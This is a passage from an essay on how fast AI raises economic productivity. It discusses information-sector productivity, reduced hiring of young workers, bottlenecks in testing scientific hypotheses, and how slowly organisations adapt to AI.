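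The signs are clearer in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. We would expect this if AI helps most with software and other digital work. However, a company that sells AI can also earn a lot with few employees, so the figures may reflect sales of AI as well as its use. Fast growth in a small industry also adds little to the total. If an industry that makes up 5% of the economy grows six percentage points faster, overall growth rises by only 0.3 points.

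The effects on employment are also concentrated. One study that Carollo and colleagues cite found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. According to 金融界, employers mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff. Beginners often do the simpler and more standardised parts of a job, while experienced workers know things about their company that are harder for AI to learn. A capability can therefore greatly affect one group of workers before it has much effect on total output.

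### When research gets stuck at testing

Scientific research is especially important here because Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends partly on AI workers producing new ideas. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. A scientist who works 40 hours a week and can spread the saved time over every stage of research could do about 20% more research.

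Many seem to be producing ideas faster than they can test them. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. By the same formula as before, if experiments take up half of a project's time, an AI that does everything else instantly can at most double the number of projects a scientist finishes.

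This is some of the best direct evidence that bottlenecks move as economists expect, but it comes from scientists' own impressions, and several of the researchers' institutions, including Google, have a stake in AI. A longer backlog can also be a good sign, because a scientist with 100 hypotheses can choose the ten most promising instead of having only ten to test. Discoveries may then improve even if the number of experiments stays the same.

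Mathematical research has fewer of these delays because a computer can check a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was far too long to check by hand, but Lean's community certified it the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A biologist with an equally impressive idea for a drug would still have to test it in patients.

### How fast can organisations change?

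In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to be transformative. But they argue that the pace of those effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. On this view, a forecaster could predict every new capability correctly and still expect the economic effects much too soon. The three researchers also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

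People have taken up AI unusually quickly. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of workers were using AI at work by November 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that share had grown by 68% in the 12 months to September.

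These figures count who uses AI, but the effect on output depends on how much of their work they do with it. Only about 10% of workers use it every day, according to 金融界. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that most companies were mainly paying for subscriptions. In a column on the survey, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), they add that measured productivity gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

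Fast adoption is therefore weaker evidence against Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan than it first appears. A company can buy subscriptions in an afternoon but may need years to redesign its work, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. Carollo and colleagues think broad productivity gains may require this kind of reorganisation, and find that companies still use AI relatively little in research and development.

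More capable AI could reduce companies' need to reorganise. Besiroglu argued in 2023 that companies had to make many costly changes for earlier machines because each machine did only a small part of the work. An AI system that could do a whole job might fit into a company much as a new employee does. If so, further capabilities could speed up organisational change. The AI of 2026 can work this way on some software work, but far less reliably where the goals are vague or the results are hard to check. Even a company staffed entirely by such systems would have to wait for clinical trials, building permits and gas turbines.
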